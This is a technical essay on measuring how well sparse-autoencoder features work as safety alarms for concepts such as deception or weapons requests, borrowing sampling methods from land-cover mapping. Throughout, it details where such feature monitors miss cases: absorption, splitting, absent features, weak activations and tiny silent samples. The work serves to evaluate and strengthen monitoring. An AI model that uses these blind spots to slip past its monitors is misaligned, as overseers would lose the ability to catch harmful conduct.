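Suppose the 2,000 silent transcripts had contained no deception. If the true rate of misses is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher rate, more than 95% of samples would contain at least one miss. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. After zero events in *n* observations, the upper 95% limit on the rate is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment causes none.

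For the silent transcripts, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Across 998,000 transcripts, that allows about 1,500 misses. With 1,600 hits, recall could be as low as 52%, even though the sample contained no misses. Recall could be slightly lower if the number of hits is also at the low end of its interval.

The limit should not be mistaken for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects never observed in trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are. A team in the position described here can say that recall is probably at least 52%, but it has no grounds for saying that it is about 52%.

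As with the ten million messages earlier, a sample can easily contain no misses by chance. Here the chance is 37% if one silent transcript in 2,000 is deceptive. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, describes the same problem. Researchers look for RNA variants that occur in tumours and not in normal tissue, but a rare variant will usually be missing from a small set of normal samples even if normal tissue contains it. When the study applied the 3/*n* limit to its 981 candidates, the matched normal samples supported the absence of only 8.

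A team that wants to claim a recall of at least 90% can use the rule in reverse to work out how many silent transcripts to check. With 1,600 hits, it can allow at most 178 misses, so it would have to check nearly 17,000 silent transcripts and find no misses. A detector with a true recall of 95% would pass that test only about a quarter of the time, because it would have about 84 misses and the sample would usually include at least one.

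### Where a feature's misses might gather

An extra stratum for a feature would consist of silent transcripts that are more likely than others to contain the concept. The team can compute the following signals for every transcript without any human labels, so it knows the size of each stratum before drawing the sample:

- **Weak activations.** The feature has a value above zero but below the threshold. This is the nearest equivalent of the middling change probabilities in the forest example.
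- **Keyword hits.** The transcript contains words associated with the concept. For weapons these might be the names of chemicals.
- **A second detector's flags.** A probe, another feature or a language model flags a transcript on which the first feature is silent.

How much such a stratum helps depends on how many of the misses it contains. Suppose 500 of the 998,000 silent transcripts contain deception, and the team puts 20,000 silent transcripts in an extra stratum. It labels 2,000 silent transcripts, 1,000 from that stratum and 1,000 from the rest.

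| Misses inside the extra stratum | Standard error of the estimated number of misses | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|
| No extra stratum used | 499 | 18 points |
| 450 of 500 | 240 | 9 points |
| 250 of 500 | 499 | 18 points |
| 10 of 500 | 692 | 25 points |

If 90% of the misses lie in the extra stratum, the standard error halves. If misses are no more common there than elsewhere, the stratum contains about 10 of them, and the team would have done better without it because half of its labels went to 2% of the transcripts. The extra stratum makes no difference when it holds half of the misses, the same as its share of the labels. As a rule of thumb, an extra stratum lowers the standard error only when its share of the misses exceeds its share of the labels. The tree crop buffer helped only a little because it held an estimated 35% of the missed area and took 25% of the labels outside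 the mapped crops.

The extra stratum can also improve the estimate of recall while lowering the minimum recall that the sample can guarantee. If the extra stratum contains 450 misses and the other 978,000 transcripts contain 50, labeling 1,000 of the others will almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, those 978,000 transcripts could still contain about 2,900 misses, so the lowest recall consistent with the sample would be about 32%. If 2,000 labels were instead spread over all the silent transcripts and found no misses, that figure would be 52%. A team that needs a dependable lower bound on recall should keep most of its labels outside the extra stratum.

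Whether a feature's misses cluster in any of these places has to be tested, because the analogy with forests doesn't settle it. Missed clearings lie near mapped ones because clearing often spreads outward from existing edges, and pixels on an edge mix forest with bare ground. Similarly, a feature may activate weakly when a transcript contains only a faint or brief instance of the concept. But a feature that learned one form of deception may have a value of exactly zero on another form, however blatant. Keywords don't depend on the feature, but a deceptive answer need not contain any particular words. A probe trained on the same kind of examples as the feature may also fail on the same transcripts. Because signals with different weaknesses are more useful together, a team could put every silent transcript with at least one of them into the extra stratum.

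### Reading in batches and weighting each input

Labelling can take less work when the examples are grouped. In cluster sampling, mappers choose a block of land at random and label many pixels inside it, which reduces travel or the number of images they have to buy. But neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so the extra labels often add less information than their number suggests. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study of land-cover area in which a block 10 kilometres on a side gave no more information than 25 or fewer randomly chosen points. They recommend cluster sampling only when the savings are substantial or the purpose requires it.

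For detectors, the natural cluster is a user's whole history. A labeller who understands one of a user's conversations can judge the next more quickly, but a user who asks for help with a weapon once may ask twenty times, and labelling those twenty requests adds little information about other users. The estimator also has to account for differences in the length of the histories. *Practical global sampling methods for estimating area and map accuracy* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) provides estimators and code for the equivalent problem in global maps, where sample units differ in area.

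Another option is to give each input its own chance of selection, instead of giving every input in a stratum the same chance. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* does this with importance sampling. Crowd workers make mistakes, so researchers usually ask several of them about the same input. The paper also uses a Bayesian method to combine their answers, which reduced the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy by a further factor of about five.

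### Correcting a model's predictions with a few labels

A language model can label all 1,000,000 transcripts, but it will make errors, and counting its labels as the truth carries those errors into the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small random sample of better labels to measure the errors and subtract them:

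estimate = average prediction over all units − average of (prediction − true label) over the labelled sample.

The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. Its precision depends on how much the prediction errors vary, so good predictions make it much more precise than an estimate from the labelled sample alone.

One test case is the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. The data covered 1,596 parcels of land, with reliable labels, many from field visits, and predictions based on satellite images. Each of 100 trials used the labels for a random subset of parcels and hid the rest. Treating the predictions as the truth gave a narrow interval that missed the correct answer. The labels alone gave a valid but wider interval, and combining the labels with the predictions gave a valid interval that was narrower than with labels alone. To show that any deforestation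 had taken place, the combined method needed 21 labels, while the method using labels alone needed 35.

Mappers already had this estimator. Olofsson describes the same formula as the "model-assisted regression estimator", with the map as the prediction, and traces it to a 1992 textbook on survey sampling. He adds that it tends to work best for continuous quantities, such as the percentage of a pixel that lost its forest. For yes-or-no classes, the stratified estimator is typically more efficient.

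Several later methods used the same deforestation data:

- *PPI++* (2023) learns how much weight to give the predictions. On the deforestation data this made almost no difference, because the predictions were already very accurate. In another of the paper's experiments, the original method did worse than the labels alone when few unlabelled units remained, and the version with an adjustable weight did better than both.
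- *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) is for cases where the prediction model itself has to learn from the scarce labels. It divides them into ten parts so that each label can serve both training and correction. Its intervals were narrower than those of the original method, and their endpoints varied less from trial to trial.
- *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) builds decision trees into the correction. With 800 labels, its intervals were 9.0% narrower than those of PPI++.

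These results don't carry over directly to rare concepts. Deforestation must have been fairly common among the 1,596 parcels for 35 labels to reveal it. If one parcel in a thousand had lost its forest, a sample of 35 would contain no deforested parcels 97% of the time.

### Strata based on a model's scores

Predictions can help decide which units to label, as well as correct the estimate. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) sort inputs into ten strata by an automatic rater's score, then apply the correction separately in each. They give more labels to strata where the automatic rater's confidence suggests that its errors vary most. On a set of document summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings without the method. The guarantee behind the intervals is asymptotic, meaning that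 it holds as the sample grows without limit and may fail in small samples.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that most of the benefit of such methods came from the strata. They took collections of model outputs that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels and compared ways of choosing which ones to reveal. Once they had divided the outputs into ten bins by score and sampled each bin in proportion to its size, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Strata and corrections draw largely on the same information, so a team that has already stratified by score gains little by also using the scores to correct its estimate.

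Allocating labels by the model's confidence had larger effects, ranging from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase across 19 question-answering systems. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top bin were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut that bin's quota from 25 labels to 5. But people judged that the cited evidence supported only 77% of the answers in that bin, so it needed more labels than the rule gave it. The same failure would be especially damaging in a search for misses. If a model confidently scored nearly every silent transcript as harmless, the rule would move labels away from the group that contains the undetected cases.

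A team might instead use a first round of labels to estimate the best quotas. Liu and colleagues found that this could reduce the error, but the 95% intervals from the pooled results contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the early labels had influenced which later ones the procedure collected. They recommend starting with a simple design that uses score bins, proportional sampling and the stratified average of the human labels. But they studied averages such as the share of answers that people preferred. In the million-transcript example, proportional sampling would give the flagged transcripts only about four of 2,200 labels. For a rare concept, it makes sense to fix the number of labels for flagged transcripts first, then apply Liu and colleagues' advice to the silent group.

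The example can also show what a model's labels would add there. Suppose a language model reads all 998,000 silent transcripts and flags 600, of which 400 really are deceptive. It overlooks the other 100 misses. The team has 2,000 human labels to spend on the silent group:

| Use of the 2,000 labels | Standard error of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|
| Random sample, model ignored | 499 |
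| Random sample, prediction-powered correction | 387 |
| All 600 flagged by the model, plus 1,400 of the others | 267 |

The correction helps because the model is wrong on 300 transcripts, fewer than the 500 misses. But a random sample of 2,000 would include none of those 300 about 55% of the time, and the calculated standard error would then be zero. Using the model as a second detector works better, because labellers check every transcript it flags and sampling error remains only among the transcripts that neither the feature nor the model flagged. If labellers found no deception in the 1,400 they checked from that group, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 2,100 further misses.

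## Evidence from inputs on which a feature fires

Most of the labels in a full assessment go to inputs on which the feature does not fire. Most published studies of features avoid that labeling work by drawing many or all of their test inputs from those on which the feature fires. Such a sample lets researchers estimate user's accuracy only for the activation levels they sampled, and it cannot show how often the feature fails to fire when the concept is present.

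### Rating the strongest activations

In a common test, raters look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, and the score is the share they say contain the concept. The test dates back to at least 2015, the year of the earliest example Oikarinen and colleagues list. Its score is the user's accuracy of a detector whose threshold is the lowest activation among those inputs.

Top examples can mislead because they depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran an early language model on four collections of sentences and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated a neuron most. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on a particular date, and those from novels described characters pulling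 things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who read only one of these lists would probably have labelled the neuron with confidence.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples, which are the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns changed with the collection of text the sentences came from, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Results were similar for top examples of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons: both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes that concept.

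In mapping terms, each collection is a different population. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the activation ranges of the ten top sentences from each overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases, a threshold low enough to flag all ten top sentences from one collection would also have flagged sentences from the other, where the pattern was often different.

### Scoring with simulated activations

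Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the raters with GPT-4 and applied the test to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron is highly active and writes a short explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, these were the top 20 of 50,000 inputs.
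2. GPT-4 then sees new excerpts together with the explanation, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

In its summary under the same title, OpenAI counts over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 but acknowledges that the vast majority of explanations score poorly. The average score was 0.147 in one layer that Atkinson and Feucht report on. By OpenAI's account, when an explanation reaches 0.8, GPT-4 considers it to cover most of what the neuron does where it is most active. That leaves open how well the explanation fits weaker activations.

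Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron activated above zero, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the text matched the neuron's explanation. They also had GPT-3.5 write sentences that contained the concept. On average, only 50% of all the test inputs on which a neuron fired matched its explanation. For instance, a neuron explained as responding to "color-related words" also fired on a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. Huang and colleagues call this percentage "recall", but it is precision when the neuron is treated as a detector.

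The 50% precision depends on the mix of corpus sentences and sentences written for the test, so it does not estimate precision on ordinary text. Still, half the firings in a test of the best-explained neurons did not fit the explanation. Within this group, a higher simulation score did not help identify the better neurons, as its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1.

### What happens at weaker activations

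Anthropic's interpretability team had concentrated on top examples in its earlier work, a weakness it wanted to correct. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one author, working blind, rated 162 features and neurons from a very small language model. The range from zero to each one's maximum activation was divided into 11 equal intervals, and he judged samples from different intervals separately, 412 in all. The median feature score was 12 out of a possible 14, while the median neuron scored 0 because he could not form a hypothesis about it. The rubric also gave points for a feature's effect on the model's output, so the score is not the share of firings that were correct. Within features, samples from the stronger intervals fitted the interpretation better than those from the weaker ones.

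For a few features whose concepts a program can recognise, the same paper gives the share of active tokens that fit the concept. The program could score every token, so the team did not need a small hand-labelled sample. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. A detector for a rare concept can thus have a high user's accuracy, at least when the concept is as easy to define as an alphabet. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they were easy to analyse.

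In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, for concepts that no simple program can recognise. They hand-picked four features, which concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They drew about 1,000 activations for each, and a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well each text matched the feature's description. The texts with the strongest activations all matched well, and the match became looser as activation fell. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The paper also describes features for deception and for bioweapons, but the ratings for the four rated features are weak evidence of how precise those would be.

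Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations, because strong ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model. For an alarm, however, every flagged message counts once, however weak the activation that triggered it, and weak activations may be the most numerous. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 messages:

| Activation | Messages | Share containing the concept | Messages containing the concept |
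|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7,000 | 25% | 1,750 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Strong | 500 | 98% | 490 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 42% | 4,240 |

A team that labels 100 messages from each band and takes the plain average estimates user's accuracy at 68%. The true figure is 42% if every firing raises an alarm, 83% if the threshold excludes the weak band, and 98% if it also excludes the medium band. The three bands are strata, so the team has to weight each band by the number of messages in it.

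In the table, raising the threshold to flag only strong activations keeps 490 of the 4,240 correct alarms, so recall falls to 12% of its earlier value. A sample of firing inputs can therefore show how recall changes between two thresholds, but not the recall at either one, since nobody has counted the messages that contain the concept and leave the feature at zero. Templeton and colleagues say they had more difficulty measuring recall.

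### Top-and-random sampling

Some researchers add random inputs to the top examples. Huang and colleagues report that the simulation scores for GPT-2 XL used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Atkinson and Feucht say the top excerpts were included because neurons activate rarely, so a purely random sample would contain too few activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this design by drawing 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random from the whole dataset, then computing one correlation from all 50.

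In land-cover mapping terms, this is a stratified sample with the weights left out. In a dataset of 100,000 inputs, the top 0.2% is a stratum of 200, so each of the 25 inputs sampled from it represents 8. The other stratum has 99,800 inputs. The 25 random inputs will nearly always all fall there, so each represents 3,992. (A random input that lands in the top group can be counted with that group.) A score that weights all 50 equally gives a top input about 500 times the influence it should have relative to a random one.

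The effect depends on how common the concept is. Suppose that the detector flags the top 200 inputs, and compare two invented concepts. The first is "animal", tested on a feature that really responds only to certain dogs. The second is a rare concept that the feature detects fairly well. The lower rows show a typical sample:

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 inputs that contain it | 200 | 160 |
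| Other 99,800 inputs that contain it | 19,960 | 140 |
| True recall | 1% | 53% |
| Found among 25 top inputs | 25 | 20 |
| Found among 25 random inputs | 5 | 0 |
| Recall from raw counts | 83% | 100% |
| Recall from weighted counts | 1% | 100% |

For the common concept, the raw counts make a very poor animal detector look good. Weighting corrects this error because the 25 hits represent 200 inputs, while the five misses represent 19,960. The same error explains why Oikarinen and colleagues found that unweighted top-and-random scores often fail to penalise overly broad explanations.

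Weighting the sampled inputs does not make the recall estimate accurate for the rare concept. There is a 97% chance that none of the 25 random inputs contains the concept, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. If one does, it counts as 3,992 misses and the estimate drops to 4%. The true recall is 53%. Even if the sample contains no misses, the miss rate among the other inputs could be as high as 11%, or about 11,000 misses, which would put recall as low as 1%.

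Huang and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only in excerpts that contain "2001". If a share *p* of excerpts do, the chance that five random excerpts include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 200, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

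For each feature, Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict activations on up to 60 short examples, ten of them random and most of the others chosen because of what activates the feature. Their main results used no weights, but in an appendix they tried restoring them. They gave each random example a weight of 1 and each example from an activation interval a weight equal to the feature's firing rate times that interval's share of the firings. Firing rates were typically between one in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to the ten random examples, on which the features hardly ever fired. Many features' scores fell close to zero. The team objected that the weighted score rewards explanations for predicting no activation nearly everywhere and heavily penalizes even a small rate of false predictions.

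Both objections are fair criticisms of a single correlation computed from so few random examples. But the weights only reflect the fact that nearly all text lies outside the firing range, and ten examples contain very little information about that text. Leaving out the weights hides this problem without fixing it. A team with only ten random examples could instead report user's accuracy from the firing inputs, weighted by interval, and state that it has no useful estimate of recall.

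Choosing the remaining inputs better can help. Labelling an entire image dataset for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600, according to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. The paper therefore uses importance sampling, which favours images likely to contribute most to the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and a cheap model's estimate of whether the concept is present. A small added constant gives every image some chance of selection, which the mappers also require for their sampling units.

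The method was designed to estimate a correlation, so its savings may not carry over to recall. If the model used to choose the sample misses the same images as the neuron, those images will rarely be sampled, and each one that is will carry a very large weight. Even estimates of correlation remain considerably uncertain. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling and rating, used 180 inputs and three raters per neuron, with an expected error of about 20% to 25%.

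### Automated scoring in 2025 and 2026

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, write that most scoring procedures still start from a one-sentence explanation and test how well a language model can use it to predict a feature's activity in new contexts. They point out that a low score may then reflect a bad explanation instead of a bad feature, and they propose scoring features without explanations. This distinction matters less for a feature used as an alarm, because its users need to know how often the alarm is right about a stated concept, regardless of who worded the concept.

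The prediction task has become simpler and cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a framework that can explain and score features in such numbers. Two tasks have become common:

- **Detection.** A language model reads whole passages and decides which of them should activate the feature, given its explanation.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

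*Automating interpretability with agents* takes its baseline explanations from Delphi, a software pipeline that includes both tasks, because companies use Delphi and consider it reliable.

EleutherAI, the research group behind detection scoring, takes firing examples from the deciles of a feature's activations and adds twenty random examples on which the feature doesn't fire. This is a clear improvement on using only the top examples. Each decile holds a tenth of the firings, so if equal numbers are drawn from each, the firing examples are in the right proportions. The share of them that the model judges to contain the concept then estimates user's accuracy for a threshold of zero without weighting. Equal intervals of activation, as in the Arabic example, would need weighting because they hold different numbers of inputs.

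The twenty examples on which the feature is silent form a separate stratum, weighted according to the feature's firing rate. Even if none of them contains the concept, the feature could still be missing it in as many as 14% of silent inputs. Averaging over thousands of features gives a much more precise estimate, so detection scores can help researchers compare whole autoencoders. But a safety team that relies on one feature needs an estimate for that feature, and twenty silent examples are far too few if the concept is rare.

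### What top examples are good for

Top examples are easy to find, and for a rare feature they may be the only practical place to start. If a feature fires on one passage in 100,000, a person reading at random would have to read about 100,000 passages to find one firing. A computer can sort the same passages by activation and show the twenty strongest. Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-4 also wrote better explanations from highly activating examples than from random ones. Huang and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that such explanations can be useful for exploring hypotheses about a model.

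Top examples can also rule out a hypothesis. If most of a supposed deception feature's twenty strongest activations are on recipes, that is enough to reject the deception label without a random sample. Top examples that fit the label are much weaker evidence for it, because many features with low user's accuracy at weaker activations, or with low recall, would also have top examples that fit.

Mappers have a similar first step. Before paying for a reference sample, they can compare a draft map with the satellite images. They can spot some faults within minutes, such as a strip of "deforestation" along the edge of a cloud or a class that stops abruptly where two images meet. They then correct the map before drawing the random sample, and they don't use the inspection to calculate the map's accuracy.

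But looking over a map can reveal both kinds of error. The mapper sees the forest labeled intact as well as the mapped clearings, and may notice a large clearing that is missing from the map. A list of a feature's top examples includes only inputs on which the feature fires. A closer equivalent is the view of 25 texts that Bricken and colleagues published, with every active feature marked on each token. Someone reading those texts could notice a passage in Arabic on which the Arabic feature doesn't fire. This works less well for rare concepts than looking over a map does, because a person can see thousands of pixels at a glance but has to read messages one at a time, and may read thousands before reaching one that the detector should have flagged.

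## Evidence from inputs known to contain the concept

To measure how much deforestation a map misses, a mapper can check it against a list of known clearings. The share that the map shows as cleared is the producer's accuracy for the clearings on that list. Similarly, interpretability researchers collect or write inputs that contain a concept and count how many make a feature fire. This finds misses without searching through thousands of inputs on which the feature doesn't fire. But the result depends on how the researchers chose or wrote the inputs, and it can't give the feature's precision.

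### Texts modelled on a feature's own examples

In 2025, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested thousands of features this way. Their main results come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its small language model Gemma 2 2B. They scored each feature in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short passages on which the feature fired. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a random draw that favoured stronger ones.
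2. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, received the 15 passages with the firing tokens marked and wrote ten new ones with the same shared traits. It got no description of the feature, because automatic descriptions had often been too general.
3. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires at all.

The team sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, and 2,061 of them met its conditions for scoring. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. A feature with clear examples can therefore still miss half or more of the similar text.

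A miss could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written a poor passage. To check this, annotators compared new passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. Many generated passages reach the key word within a few tokens, and features fired less reliably on those, which explains some of the failures.

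Autoencoders with more features had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared across seven autoencoder designs, and in Gemma Scope it remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire.

These averages leave out many features. A feature that fires on fewer than about one token in 133,000 would not usually yield the required 15 passages. Each remaining feature also had to fire on at least 90% of its own passages after the team cut them to about 20 tokens. That condition alone removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. A feature for deception might fail both conditions, because deception is rare and often takes more than 20 tokens to recognise.

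Ten passages are also too few to judge one feature. If a feature fires on nine of ten, its true sensitivity could be between about 55% and nearly 100%, even if the passages are independent.

A bigger problem when building an alarm is that the feature itself determines the test inputs. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" fires only on lies about money. GPT-4.1-mini would then write ten more lies about money, and the feature could score 100% while missing every other kind of deception. A mapper would have the same problem if the list of known clearings included only places that resemble those already on the map.

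### How a narrow feature leaves holes in a general one

One cause of misses is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*. Their main example is a feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short".

This happens because autoencoders are trained to rebuild the model's activity accurately while using few features at once. When the model processes "short", its activity contains information about both the word and its first letter. The autoencoder could represent this with two features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can store both pieces of information in the "short" feature and leave the general feature at zero. This rebuilds the activity just as accurately with one fewer active feature. The general feature then detects words that start with S, except "short".

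Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four true features. One fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an autoencoder recovered them perfectly. They then let one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did. The autoencoder's version of the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed 5 of every 25 cases. Its precision was still 100%, but its recall fell to 80%.

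In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers checked which feature the model's spelling depended on. When the word was "short", switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching off that feature had no significant effect. The model had the first-letter information, but in a feature that nobody looking for words starting with S would have chosen.

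Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those that used fewer features at a time. The higher rate in wider autoencoders fits their lower sensitivity, although Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of that decline absorption explains. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counted only cases in which the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had clearly replaced it.

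An absorbed case has an activation of zero, so a team looking for misses won't recover it by lowering the threshold or find it in an extra stratum of weak activations. A stratum of inputs on which the feature doesn't fire but narrower, related features do might work better. For deception, the narrower features could include ones for forged documents or false excuses. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for a safety-relevant concept.

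Land-cover maps can have similar gaps. If a map has separate classes for forest and oil palm plantations, a user who counts plantations as forest will find none of them in the forest class. The user can combine the two classes because the map's legend lists both. An autoencoder has no legend, so someone has to discover which features activate on the missing cases in place of the expected one.

The narrow concept can also be the one that loses its feature. *HiPACE*, a 2026 study, calls this absorption too and calculates when it is the cheaper solution. *HiPACE* (2026) considers *k* related concepts that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, each differing from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount *α*. Using one fruit feature instead of *k* separate ones saves *k* − 1 active features but loses the differences, which adds an error of *kα*². If each active feature costs *λ*,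 the shared feature is cheaper when

*λ* > *α*²*k* / (*k* − 1).

The fruit feature would have high recall as an apple detector, but it would also fire on bananas and pears. Similarly, a request for a nerve agent might activate only a general chemistry feature, and an alarm based on that feature would also flag many chemistry homework questions.

### Whether to score several features as one detector

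An autoencoder sometimes divides a concept among several features, which researchers call splitting. In one autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues examined, one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Each detects its own kind of token well but has low recall for "starts with L".

The researchers looked for such splits using *k*-sparse probing, which picks the *k* most useful features for a concept and trains a small probe on them alone. If adding one more feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of the split. A second feature clearly helped for the letter L but made little difference for N.

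Mappers often combine classes. A user who only needs to know where forest is can merge evergreen and deciduous forest, so confusion between the two no longer counts as an error. The merged class needs its own accuracy figures, calculated from the merged error matrix. Likewise, if an alarm goes off when any of several features fires, the combined rule is the detector, and the relevant precision and recall are those of the rule.

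Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs contain the concept, and two features each detect part of it:

| Rule for flagging an input | Concept inputs flagged | Other inputs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A fires | 480 | 120 | 48% | 80% |
| Feature B fires | 400 | 200 | 40% | 67% |
| Either fires | 850 | 320 | 85% | 73% |
| Both fire | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% |

Each feature looks like a poor detector when scored alone, but at least one of the two fires in most cases. Requiring both to fire would lose nearly all of those cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same loss in real image and text data, where sparse features may cover different parts of a concept.

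Adding features also adds false alarms, however. If the team added twenty more that each contributed 5 new hits and 100 new false alarms, recall would rise to 95% but precision would fall to 29%. Absorption makes this tradeoff worse, because every absorbed case may need a feature of its own. The team should also choose its features on one labelled sample and score the combination on another, because with a million features to choose from, some will match the first sample by chance.

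Newer training methods try to prevent the problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn general and specific features as a hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to training that treats each input separately, and adds a penalty for inconsistency between inputs. It reports significantly less splitting and absorption, with no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity.

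### Concept detection in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to compare autoencoders on many tests, and used it on more than 200 autoencoders. Two of the tests concern concept detection. One measures absorption on the first-letter task. The other uses *k*-sparse probing, usually with a single feature, on 35 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the programming language of a file.

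A design called Matryoshka did best on both tests at the usual levels of sparsity. It learns general and specific features at the same time, which seems to protect the general ones. As width increased, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka. However, Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka's features also became less sensitive as width grew.

The probing scores differed little between autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports that for one Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 features, the best single feature for each task had an average accuracy of 72%, and the best five together reached 85%. Karvonen and colleagues report 65% for a baseline that uses entries of the model's activations instead of autoencoder features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues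 (2026) also found that autoencoder features separate concepts better than the original neurons do.

The benchmark is an incomplete test of a detector meant to serve as an alarm. Its probing tasks report plain accuracy, which doesn't reveal recall. Karvonen and colleagues also chose tasks in which at least 20% of the inputs contained the concept, so they never tested a rare one. The professions and programming languages they did test are probably easier to recognise than deception.

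### Concepts that have no feature

An autoencoder may also have no feature for a concept. *Resurrecting the Salmon*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), reports an example from Templeton and colleagues' work in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several designs on artificial data with 3,200 known true features. Three of them reproduced 67% to 73% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well and still lack a feature for a particular concept.

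Templeton and colleagues suggested that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take an autoencoder with a billion features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) propose an approach that needs less compute in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a small set of examples from the domain of interest, search a large text collection for similar passages, and continue training an existing autoencoder on what they find. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of training text.

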